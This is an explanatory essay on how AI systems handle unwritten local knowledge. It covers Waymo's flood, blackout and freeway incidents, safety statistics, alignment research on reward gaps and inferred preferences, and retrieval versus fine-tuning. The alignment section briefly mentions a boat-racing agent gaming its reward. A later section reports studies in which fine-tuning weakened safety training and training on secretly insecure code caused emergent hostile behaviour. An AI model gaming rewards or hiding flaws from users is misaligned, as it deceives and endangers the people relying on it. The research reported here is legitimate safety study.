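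The cars therefore had the right rule, and some also detected their own uncertainty. But they lacked the information that power was out across whole districts and every signal there would be dark, which was obvious to anyone in the city that evening. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they would request help from remote staff less often. The blackout also exposed a weakness in relying on remote staff. A few people can support a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times, and cars with the same software tend to have trouble with the same events.

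Local knowledge could have made up for weak judgment in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, when a Waymo car with no passengers came to a flooded section of a 40-mile-an-hour road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. A sensible driver new to the city would have stopped, so the car lacked general competence here. But a resident who knew which roads flood would have taken another route before seeing the water. Waymo's first remedy was closer to the resident's approach. On the same day, it changed its maps and used weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. Waymo could supply local knowledge as an operating limit much faster than it could improve the cars' judgment.

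Freeway closures have been the hardest problem to fix. Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Fox News. In April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones in six incidents on two days. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

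Waymo could have learned of the Phoenix closures before the cars set off and kept them away. In that sense, local knowledge was missing. But the closures also had signs, which a driver new to Phoenix would have obeyed. Waymo addressed both faults. It changed how the cars respond to construction zones, possibly by retraining them, and had its operations staff do more to identify planned closures and help cars that entered them anyway. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

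After that remedy, Waymo's cars had at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to a later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but within days three more cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", according to *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and, on 19 November, filed two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company was still working on a remedy for cars entering closed lanes, and reported no collisions or injuries from these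 incidents.

A driver unfamiliar with local practice could probably have avoided one of the incidents behind the ban. California's highway patrol sometimes creates a "traffic break", in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold vehicles back while crews clear the road ahead. A Waymo car tried to drive past one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting a traffic break soon after moving to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car because the officer plainly didn't want anyone to overtake.

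Hogan concludes that driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules. His experience also suggests that the social knowledge needed here was not very local. People learn how to behave around the police by growing up in a society, so this is collective tacit knowledge, but most of it holds in every state. Central training should suit such knowledge well, because examples from one city help in the next. The second of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic and then something briefly hid the officer from view. This also suggests that the missing knowledge was not very local, because any adult would have assumed that the officer was still there.

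Most of these failures therefore came mainly from weak general competence, judged by the test of the competent stranger. Recalls may exaggerate this pattern, since regulators act on conduct that any driver can see is wrong. A car that regularly annoys one neighbourhood because it doesn't know how people there share narrow streets won't cause a recall, though it may get into more minor crashes there.

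### How little a clean start can show

A company entering a new city would like to show that its cars are safe there before it carries the public. Suppose they have driven *n* miles without injuring anyone. If injury crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record is:

P(no injury crashes in *n* miles) = e^(−*rn*)

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would therefore have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the true rate, a method called the *rule of three*.

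If a fleet drives 100,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on its injury-crash rate is one per 33,000 miles. The human benchmarks in Waymo's five areas range from about one per 150,000 miles to one per 510,000, so the cars could still be several times as dangerous as human drivers. Showing that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers would take between about 450,000 and 1.5 million miles without an injury crash, depending on the area. Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would have covered about 275,000 miles in the eight weeks between the San Diego announcement and the opening of the service.

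Serious injuries are rarer, so comparing their rates takes far more driving. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which gives an upper bound of about 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22 there. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would still have had about a 15% chance of no such crashes over that distance. Waymo's cars also had none in Los Angeles, but over 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.045, well below the human benchmark of 0.15 there.

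The calculation also assumes that the driving system stays the same. The August 2025 release changed how Waymo's cars behaved around school buses, so incident-free miles driven before it were poor evidence of how the cars would behave afterwards. When a company updates its software frequently, each update partly reduces the value of its past record.

Developers can learn more from each mile by studying events that are more common than injuries, such as hard braking, near misses and moments when the specialist took over. They can also replay difficult scenes in simulation. These methods work if the events correlate with injuries in the new city as they did in the old ones, and if the simulation includes whatever is different about the new city.

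The claim that driverless cars will be safe in a new city rests mainly on that city's similarity to those where they already operate. Waymo's steady injury rates across five areas justify some confidence in the next American city with similar roads and weather. They are weaker evidence for Denver, because none of the five areas has regular winter snow. Waymo has tested its cars in snow, but when it opened in Denver on 1 September, it had not yet carried the public through a winter there.

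Madrid is even less like the cities where Waymo collected its safety data. On its page for future customers there, Waymo promises rides that cut serious crashes by 95%, "based on data collected in the U.S. cities" where it operates commercially. Spanish roads have different signs, more roundabouts and drivers with different expectations of one another. Wayve's experience suggests that a system can learn many of these differences in a few weeks, but that would be far too little driving to show whether the 95% figure holds in Madrid.

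## Unwritten local norms as a problem for aligning AI, 2018 to 2026

People who give an AI system a task leave out most of what it mustn't do along the way. Researchers in *alignment*, who try to make AI systems do what people actually want, encountered unwritten local knowledge through this problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a *reward function*, a formula that scores its actions and their results. Anything the designer left out of the formula doesn't affect the score. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

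A more careful designer might have prevented that, but omissions that depend on the place are harder to prevent. In a standard example, a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room later finds a vase in its path. A rule against breaking vases would help in most rooms. It would be wrong if the boxes held urgent medical equipment and nobody cared about the vase. The rule would be right again if the patients held the vase sacred.

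### Who fills the gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) pointed out in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that economists and lawyers had long studied the same problem in contracts between people, which leave many conditions unwritten. A contract might simply require delivery of 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Nobody can foresee every such case, and writing them all down would cost too much. Some conditions are also hard to describe in terms that a court could check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons, so we should expect reward functions to be routinely faulty.

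A person hired to carry boxes would walk around a vase in her way even if her contract didn't mention it. If she broke it, she would expect to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unstated duties *implied terms*. Custom settles most of them, and a court can decide the rest. Both sides are willing to sign an incomplete contract because they can roughly predict how its gaps will be filled.

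An AI system needs another source for these terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that building a community's norms into it would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary so much with context. They wanted the system to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and to count that condemnation against those actions. It would need to do both, because a system that only made the prediction could foresee anger over a broken vase and still break it. Learning one user's preferences wouldn't be enough either, because a manager in a hurry may not mind about the vase when everyone else in the building does.

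They also took a warning from economics that paying teachers according to test scores may reduce the teaching of creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary can therefore work better. Similarly, a strong reward for speed could make a driverless car worse at accommodating other drivers. Unwritten norms are among the hardest things for a site to measure, so an AI system may follow them less as the site rewards it more precisely for what it can measure.

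The comparison with contracts doesn't explain how a machine would discover what a particular community condemns, which is the hardest part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left this open because they proposed a research programme and did not build a system. A new employee, by contrast, has spent years learning what people object to, and has a wage and a reputation to lose.

### What an intact vase reveals

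*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) suggested that a robot could learn some of what its instructions leave out by looking at the room. People have already arranged and looked after the places they use, so the state of a room is evidence of what they want. In the main example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been moving about the room, so the robot infers that she has been walking round it.

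The robot starts with the room as it finds it, *s*₀, and a guess at Alice's values, *θ*. These values are a set of weights on features such as the number of broken vases. It works out how someone with those values would probably have acted over the previous *T* steps, and how likely the room would then be to end up in its present state:

P(*s*₀ | *θ*) = Σ P(start) × Π [ π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *θ*) × P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ]

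Here π is the probability that a person with values *θ* takes action *a* in state *s*, and the term after it is the probability that the action leads to the next state. The product runs over the steps of one possible past, and the sum covers every past that could have ended in *s*₀. The robot then adjusts *θ* to maximize the probability of the room it observes. Shah and colleagues assumed that people choose almost at random between options of similar value, but nearly always take an option that is much better than the others.

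An intact vase is better evidence that people care about it if the room is busy. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and a person who does care has a 0.1% chance. After one crossing, an intact vase is hardly evidence of care, because it would survive a careless person 90% of the time. After 50 crossings, it would still be intact only about 0.5% of the time if people didn't care about it, and 95% of the time if they did. The carpet provides no such evidence, since it would look the same whether or not people liked walking on it.

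Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. The robot combined its instructions with the values it had inferred, and the researchers compared it with simpler robots, including one that tried to leave everything as it found it.

| Test | Follows instructions only | Also avoids change | Also infers Alice's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on Alice's usual route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
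| Toy train moving on a track | Causes damage | Breaks the train to stop it moving | Leaves vase and train intact |
| Apples to pick, with no instruction to pick them | Has no reason to pick them | Does nothing | Picks them |
| Toy train that needs a new battery, with no instruction to supply one | Lets it stop | Lets it stop | Supplies the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

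The far-away vase shows a weakness in the method. Alice would never have gone near the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked straight through it. The robot avoided breaking the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past it.

The inference therefore needs a good model of how people act in that room, which is itself local knowledge. It also needs a rough estimate of how long they have been acting there. When the robot assumed that Alice had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concluded that she didn't want apples very much. Shah and colleagues also gave the robot the rules of its world and a list of features that might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with models that the system learned, and the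 system reproduced a simulated physical skill from a single state. But that state came from a simulated agent performing the skill as well as possible, and people in a real workplace are less consistent.

Similar reasoning could help at the chemical works whose crew never closes a certain outlet valve first. Under this model of behaviour, operators who didn't care about the order would vary it, so years of logs showing one order are some evidence that somebody cares. People also keep to an order out of habit, so a system that reasoned this way would sometimes protect a routine that didn't matter, though during a shutdown that mistake usually does little harm.

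### Conduct that fits the place

Language models start with much more information about people than Shah's robot, which had only what it could infer from the room. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) revisits a 2016 puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers had expected such common sense to be hard to specify. A language model has already learned that a phone is more likely than a wrapper to belong to somebody, so its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

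Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together despite deep disagreements because they have norms and institutions for managing conflict, so they don't think alignment should mean finding values that everybody shares. They instead judge conduct by whether it is *appropriate*, meaning that it fits the context and the group. A *convention* is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. It becomes a *norm* when people across a large group, including strangers, habitually approve of it or disapprove of the alternative. Norms can be explicit, such as laws, or implicit, such as how close to stand in conversation, which people can judge case by case but can't reduce to one agreed rule. Friends and families also have standards that depend on their own history, such as whose turn it is to pay for dinner.

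The theory also holds that people manage this mostly by continuing the sequence of events so far with whatever is likely to come next, much as a language model continues a text. If this is right, it helps explain how a model can pick up unstated norms, and it suggests how a model would go wrong at a new site. In an invented example, nurses at a clinic keep empty medicine wrappers until the end of a shift to count the doses. A robot that behaved like a typical janitor would throw them away.

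Leibo and colleagues think no single standard of conduct would suit every site. An assistant may swear when working for a comedy writer but not for a kindergarten teacher. They would like many AI systems that communities can customise, rather than one that always talks like a company's customer service department. But a community can customise a system only with what its members can tell or show it, and the clinic's nurses might not think to mention the wrappers.

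### Whether a machine has to belong

Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge implies that a machine would have to belong to a society to acquire it. In a 2016 lecture, he said that computers would not mimic human performance until they could be embedded in social life. Language models have since led him to soften this view. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) accepts that their learning is much closer to human socialisation than that of 1980s expert systems. He also thinks someone who spends long enough talking with a group can learn to sound just like a member without ever doing its work, which is encouraging for a machine that has only language.

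Collins's remaining objection is that language models learn in the wrong order. Children first pick up language and a basic moral sense, including the difference between truth and lies, in the family. A language model skips that stage and learns from the internet, and people try to correct it afterwards. Collins thinks this explains why an early ChatGPT gave him a fluent list of six books he had supposedly written, when at least three were not his. He allows that a model might one day get the equivalent of a childhood if it could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

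Models have acquired a good deal of collective knowledge without growing up among people. In the simulated offices of CoworkerBench, the average agent was about as discreet as human professionals. But discretion at work is a norm of a whole society, and people write about it a lot. Specialist groups and night shifts write down far less about their own norms. In a 2014 study that Collins and Thorne draw on, for example, gravitational-wave physicists had ignored a fringe paper largely because of what they had picked up in conversation.

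In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up custom models to prioritise selected fringe physics papers and compared their answers with those of experts and standard models. They concluded that fringe material can easily influence a model. Because the researchers had told the models to favour these papers, the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions. The finding still matters for workplaces, where someone may give a model an outdated manual that every experienced employee knows to ignore.

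Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested more directly which concepts models can pass on in words. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another saw only the labelled texts and wrote down the rule it thought had produced them. The researchers checked whether the two rules gave matching labels on new texts. They tested 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, journalism and peer review on 14 models of different sizes. For 321 concepts, the match already met the standard set by simple rules that a program can check. For another 884, it was still improving as the models got stronger, but for 65 it levelled off below the standard. GPT-5.6, which was far more capable than any of the 14, didn't meet the standard on any of those 65.

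People often agree about the concepts the models failed on, such as whom a dark joke is aimed at. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of these 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or well on 28 of the 37. Spangher and colleagues connect the 65 concepts with Collins's collective knowledge because an unusually large number concerned identity and social groups, but that category made up only 23% of them, or about 15. The test also requires a model to recover a written rule, and people can't write such rules for much of their tacit knowledge, so a model could fail the test and still apply the concept well.

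### Dividing preferences into three parts

A companion study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this difficulty by also training a model directly on people's choices. The researchers collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts from mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They turned these into 42 prediction tasks, such as whether a conference will accept a paper, whether a newspaper will put a story on its homepage or how many votes a joke will get.

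For each task they built three predictors. One used only programs that check a text automatically, for instance by running the tests on a piece of software. Another added written criteria, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applied to each text. The full model also learned from the texts themselves and from people's past choices, so it could pick up patterns that nobody had described. The researchers scored each predictor by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing, and defined two gaps:

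verifiability gap = AUROC(programs and criteria) − AUROC(programs)

articulability gap = AUROC(full model) − AUROC(programs and criteria)

In predicting votes on stories in one Reddit forum, programs and criteria scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The difference, 0.127, is the articulability gap. With 0.5 subtracted from each score, programs and criteria account for about 57% of the full model's predictive performance.

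A gap like this might only mean that the researchers had missed some criteria, so they estimated how many were missing with a method ecologists use to count animals. If each new search mostly turns up criteria already found, few are left to find. They also tried better wording and stronger judges, and removed irrelevant clues such as the time of a post, but none of this closed the gaps.

At least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law could be put into words, compared with 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks still had gaps of up to 28% in coding and 26% in mathematics. Humour was easier to describe than the researchers had expected, though hard for programs to check. Gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision. In academia, for example, 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes could be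 put into words, but only 58% of what it could predict about citations, which depend on many more people. This fits Collins's idea of knowledge that belongs to a group, but the correlation between gap size and the number of people involved was moderate (0.46) and covered only 28 tasks.

Spangher and colleagues use the neutral word "gap" for the remainder, rather than "tacit knowledge", because they have only ruled out several other explanations. They have not shown directly that the full model learned what Polanyi or Collins meant by tacit knowledge, and they do not claim that it captured everything people know about these tasks.

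The result is still encouraging for central training, because a model learned things from people's choices that a long list of criteria had missed. But most of the tasks supplied thousands of past decisions, and few crews record that many judgements about what is acceptable on their shift. The tasks also concern the quality of writing and other creative work. Earlier research that Spangher and colleagues cite is closer to safety. In it, food inspectors who saw identical conditions and followed the same code reached different verdicts in 60% of cases. They came to agree more by reviewing one another's work rather than by getting more rules.

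### Norms that a system should not learn

A system that learned local norms perfectly could still do harm. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate conduct isn't always good, noting that people in slave-owning societies thought slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks more often than men, and are asked to do them more often. An AI assistant that learned from past practice whom to ask would continue this pattern, and its users might not notice anything wrong.

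Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a system to predict a community's reactions to an action, "whatever its content". In a workplace that punishes people for reporting danger, such a system would learn that reporting danger is wrong. Shah's method has a similar problem because it assumes that people wanted the results of their actions. Crews at the Texas City refinery routinely filled a tower above the range of its level transmitter during startups. From the startup records, the method could correctly infer that the crews wanted the tower that full, even though this was dangerous.

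One answer is to give wider norms priority over narrower ones, so that the law or general engineering practice can overrule a crew's habit. Central training helps here because it exposes a model to what is normal at other sites. At Texas City, that knowledge would have been a reason to object to the crew's habit. At the chemical works, where the drawings are out of date, it would wrongly count against the crew's habit with the valves. In both places the local habit conflicts with general knowledge, and the logs alone wouldn't show which to trust. Somebody would have to find out why each habit exists. Following the habit in the meantime would be safe at the chemical works but unsafe at Texas City.

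## Giving a language model a site's documents and records, 2020 to 2026

If someone finds out why a crew has a certain habit, the explanation still has to reach the model, either through retrieval, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or through fine-tuning, which changes them. Retrieval got its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation, from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), retrieval is now the default for companies that need a model to answer questions about documents it wasn't trained on.

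### How retrieval works

Retrieval starts before anyone asks a question. Software splits the site's documents into passages, and a small separate model turns each passage into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into an embedding too, and the software compares it with every passage. If all the lists are scaled to the same length of 1, the similarity between a question *q* and a passage *p* is:

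similarity(*q*, *p*) = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

A score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The software inserts the best matches into the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them.

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used passages of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Neighbouring passages overlapped by 300 tokens, so a sentence near a boundary kept some of its context. The software found the 20 passages closest to the question, a second model reordered them by reading each one alongside the question, and the top four went into the input.

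Splitting documents into passages can make a model's answers less accurate. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, gave a model questions about 117 news articles, which it could search by keyword. When the search returned only the best-matching article, the model did almost as well as when the researchers gave it the right one. When the search returned five short passages, accuracy fell significantly. A passage from a plant manual could similarly lose the heading that identifies the pump it describes.

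### A rule that nobody wrote down

On one unit at the invented chemical works, the crew must never close a certain outlet valve first, because contractors removed the relief line that protected the pipe behind it. Suppose the works also has a general shutdown guide that is right for every other unit. A new operator asks the system which valve to close first on this unit. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

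| Passage | Embedding | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| General guide: close outlet valves before inlet valves | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| This unit's procedure, which lists the valves in no order | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.94 |
| Note on a drawing: a relief line protects the outlet pipe | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Holiday rota | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The general guide scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. If the software gives the model the top three passages, the model will probably tell the operator to close the outlet valve first, cite the guide, and add that a relief line protects the pipe. The documents are genuine and the search has worked as designed, but a similarity score only ranks the passages that exist, so one always comes first even if nobody wrote the answer down.

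Real systems sometimes treat missing information as evidence that something didn't happen. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives the example of a question about how much money a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The search found text about 2018 that didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing, when it should have answered that the documents didn't contain the information.

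One remedy is to check whether the passages contain an answer before the model gives one. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sufficient Context* that when the passages were insufficient, leading models of the time often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of that drop is welcome, since the passages often contained the answer. As a separate check, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether the passages were sufficient in 115 difficult cases and was right in 93% of them.

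That check wouldn't protect the outlet valve, because the general guide would pass it. Joren and colleagues count passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer, even a wrong one, because a system in use has no answer key to compare with. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on this harder problem by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Instructing the models to abstain did not work. A stronger model might notice when a passage conflicts with the others or with what it already knows, but at the chemical works the documents all agree.

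### What longer inputs change

In 2020, GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once. By 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million, or roughly 700,000 words. A small plant could give such a model every manual, drawing and email it has, instead of first searching for the relevant passages.

Reading all the documents together removes the mistakes that come from splitting and searching them, and lets a model connect documents that no single question would bring up together. If the works had kept the contractors' invoice for removing the relief line, a model that read both the invoice and the drawings might notice that the drawings were out of date. A site can also give the model hundreds of examples of good work along with its written rules.

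A longer input can't supply knowledge that nobody recorded. Even for recorded facts, adding more text can soon stop helping. When Joren and colleagues raised the limit on source text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, slightly more of their questions became answerable, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no further difference. Their sources were short collections chosen for each question, so a site with thousands of scattered emails might gain more. But the site would have to pay to process all those emails again for each question, unless the supplier can store and reuse some of the results.

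### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning works like pretraining on a smaller scale, using the site's text or the right answers to its questions as data. Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many sites use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021.

A model keeps most of its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA leaves them alone and trains two thin matrices beside them, *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

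adapted weights = *W* + *BA*

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a matrix the same size as *W*, so the product can be added to *W*. But *B* and *A* together have only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to train, 256 times fewer than *W*. The 8 is the adapter's *rank*, the maximum number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. A site can choose a higher rank if it needs more.

At two bytes per number, this adapter takes up about 131 kilobytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for *W*. A developer can therefore run one general model and load a different adapter for each site, so the copies no longer have identical weights. Some hospitals have gone further and trained whole models on their own records.

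### Facts, style and upkeep

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on more than 10,000 questions about events in 2024, which were not in the training data of the three small models they tested. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| What the researchers gave the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 28–33% |
| Further training on the text of articles about the events | 32–39% |
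| Retrieval from the articles | 65–75% |
| Further training on questions and answers about the events | 81–88% |

Training on the articles themselves barely helped. Training on questions and answers worked best, but the test favoured this method. One model wrote the training questions and another wrote the test questions, but both used the same source material and the same multiple-choice format, so the trained models had already been taught both the facts and the format of the test. A site that trained its model this way would have to know beforehand which facts mattered, which is usually the difficulty with unwritten knowledge.

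Abonizio and colleagues found much the same with their 117 news articles. The model learned little from further training on the originals. It learned much more when the researchers added many rewordings of each article, though it could lose some general ability in the process. They remark that a small piece of information shouldn't take 20 versions to learn. Both studies used small models from around 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But a rare local fact, such as the error in one gauge, may appear only once in a site's records, which is enough for retrieval.

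Fine-tuning has a clearer effect on style. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval at BMW, using sections of car manuals and tickets recording quality faults. After fine-tuning, the average length of GPT-4o's answers about the manuals fell from 166 tokens to 26, close to the length of the terse answers it was trained on, with no detectable change in how many were right. Retrieval made the answers much more accurate, and with it small open models matched large commercial ones. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the documents and marked the answers, so the study tested whether the models could find what the documents contained.

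Sturm and colleagues also counted the cost of people's time. They assumed that checking an answer costs $0.10 and that finding the answer by hand costs $1. If the user checks one answer and does the work by hand when it is wrong, the expected cost of a question is:

cost = model's fee + $0.10 + $1 × (1 − share of answers that are right)

A system that is right 80% of the time costs about 30 cents plus the fee. One that is right less than 10% of the time costs more than having no system. The full formula also allows for users who try again. Under that formula, one unadapted model cost $1.43 per question on the fault tickets. Retrieval was the cheapest method overall, despite its longer inputs, because people had fewer mistakes to correct. But the formula assumes that the user catches every wrong answer, and the operator who asks about the outlet valve can check the reply only by closing the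 valve.

Fine-tuning had done better in a 2024 study by Microsoft researchers. In *RAG vs Fine-tuning*, Balaguer and colleagues tested models on farming questions whose answers depended on the location. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and retrieval added another 5. Those models are long out of date, but *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) also found benefits. Fine-tuning raised the share of expected facts that appeared in answers by 22 to 25 points, and smaller fine-tuned models outscored much larger general ones. But precision fell 11 points for GPT-4o mini, meaning that a larger share of the claims in its answers were not among the expected facts. The paper recommends fine-tuning where knowledge is stable and the internet connection is poor.

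Much local knowledge changes over time. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (2026) points out that pesticide approvals, disease alerts and local policies all go out of date. With retrieval, the next answer can use a new version of a document as soon as somebody replaces the old one, and the user can see which document an answer came from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. Retrieval still depends on somebody replacing the document, and nobody at the chemical works replaced the drawings.

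Training on examples can help most with judgement. Spangher and colleagues found that a model trained on people's past choices predicted new ones better than long lists of written criteria did. A site with thousands of recorded decisions could train a model on them in the same way. The decisions would need to be good, because fine-tuning on bad ones can make a model behave badly well beyond the task.

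### How fine-tuning can weaken safety training

Before release, developers train a model to behave well, including by refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the results of this training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that a customer could weaken the safety training by accident. The researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, then tried harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to about 5% of these requests before fine-tuning and about 32% afterwards. For one version of Llama 2, the figure rose from under 1% to about 16%.

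Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the requests in the training examples explained that the insecure code was for a security class. A version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported such answers in up to half of cases for some models.

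In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, which is closer to what might happen at a workplace. They also found that brief further training on about 120 good examples could reverse the effect. A site could unintentionally train a model on bad practice, because old records may contain plenty of it, as the startup records from Texas City did. It is uncertain whether such records would make a model careless elsewhere, because the bad advice in the experiment was deliberate and real records mix good practice with bad.

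A site that fine-tunes a model therefore needs to repeat the developer's safety tests afterwards, as well as test the new skill. Fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to add caution either. Joren and colleagues trained models on examples in which the right response was "I don't know", and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Retrieval avoids this risk because it doesn't change the weights, though a bad document can still mislead the model.

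### What customer support chats taught a model

Manuals and tickets contain what people chose to write down for others. Records of people at work also show what they do without explaining it, so they might contain tacit knowledge. The best evidence for this comes from an American company that sells business software to small firms. Its technical support staff, mostly in the Philippines, help customers by text chat, and the company keeps the chats.

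Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied what happened when the company gave suggestions from a model based on GPT-3 to some of these staff. The supplier had fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with their results, such as whether the customer's problem was solved and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Nobody had to ask the top performers for their methods. Staff could use, edit or ignore the model's suggestions.

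The data covered 3 million chats by 5,172 people, of whom 1,636 got the tool, at different times. With the tool, they solved 15% more problems per hour, up from about 2 to 2.3. Less skilled and less experienced staff improved most, by 30%, and people who had the tool and two months in the job did as well as people without it who had more than six months. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little. Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

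The model probably passed on some of the top performers' tacit knowledge. Good support staff, for instance, ask more questions before they offer a solution, and supervisors spend much of their time coaching new staff. After the tool arrived, weaker staff began to write more like stronger staff. They also kept some of their gains when software failures stopped the suggestions, so they had learned something from the tool. But the tool also linked to the company's technical documents and saved typing, and the figures don't separate these benefits from those of sharing tacit knowledge. Most of the average gain was in speed. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance.

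A larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 new support staff an assistant trained on its service chats. Over four weeks, staff with the assistant identified customers' problems 7.9% faster, and their ratings rose slightly, by 0.04 on a five-point scale. Weaker staff gained most. But customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Among the top fifth of staff, ratings fell and more customers came back, possibly because using the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

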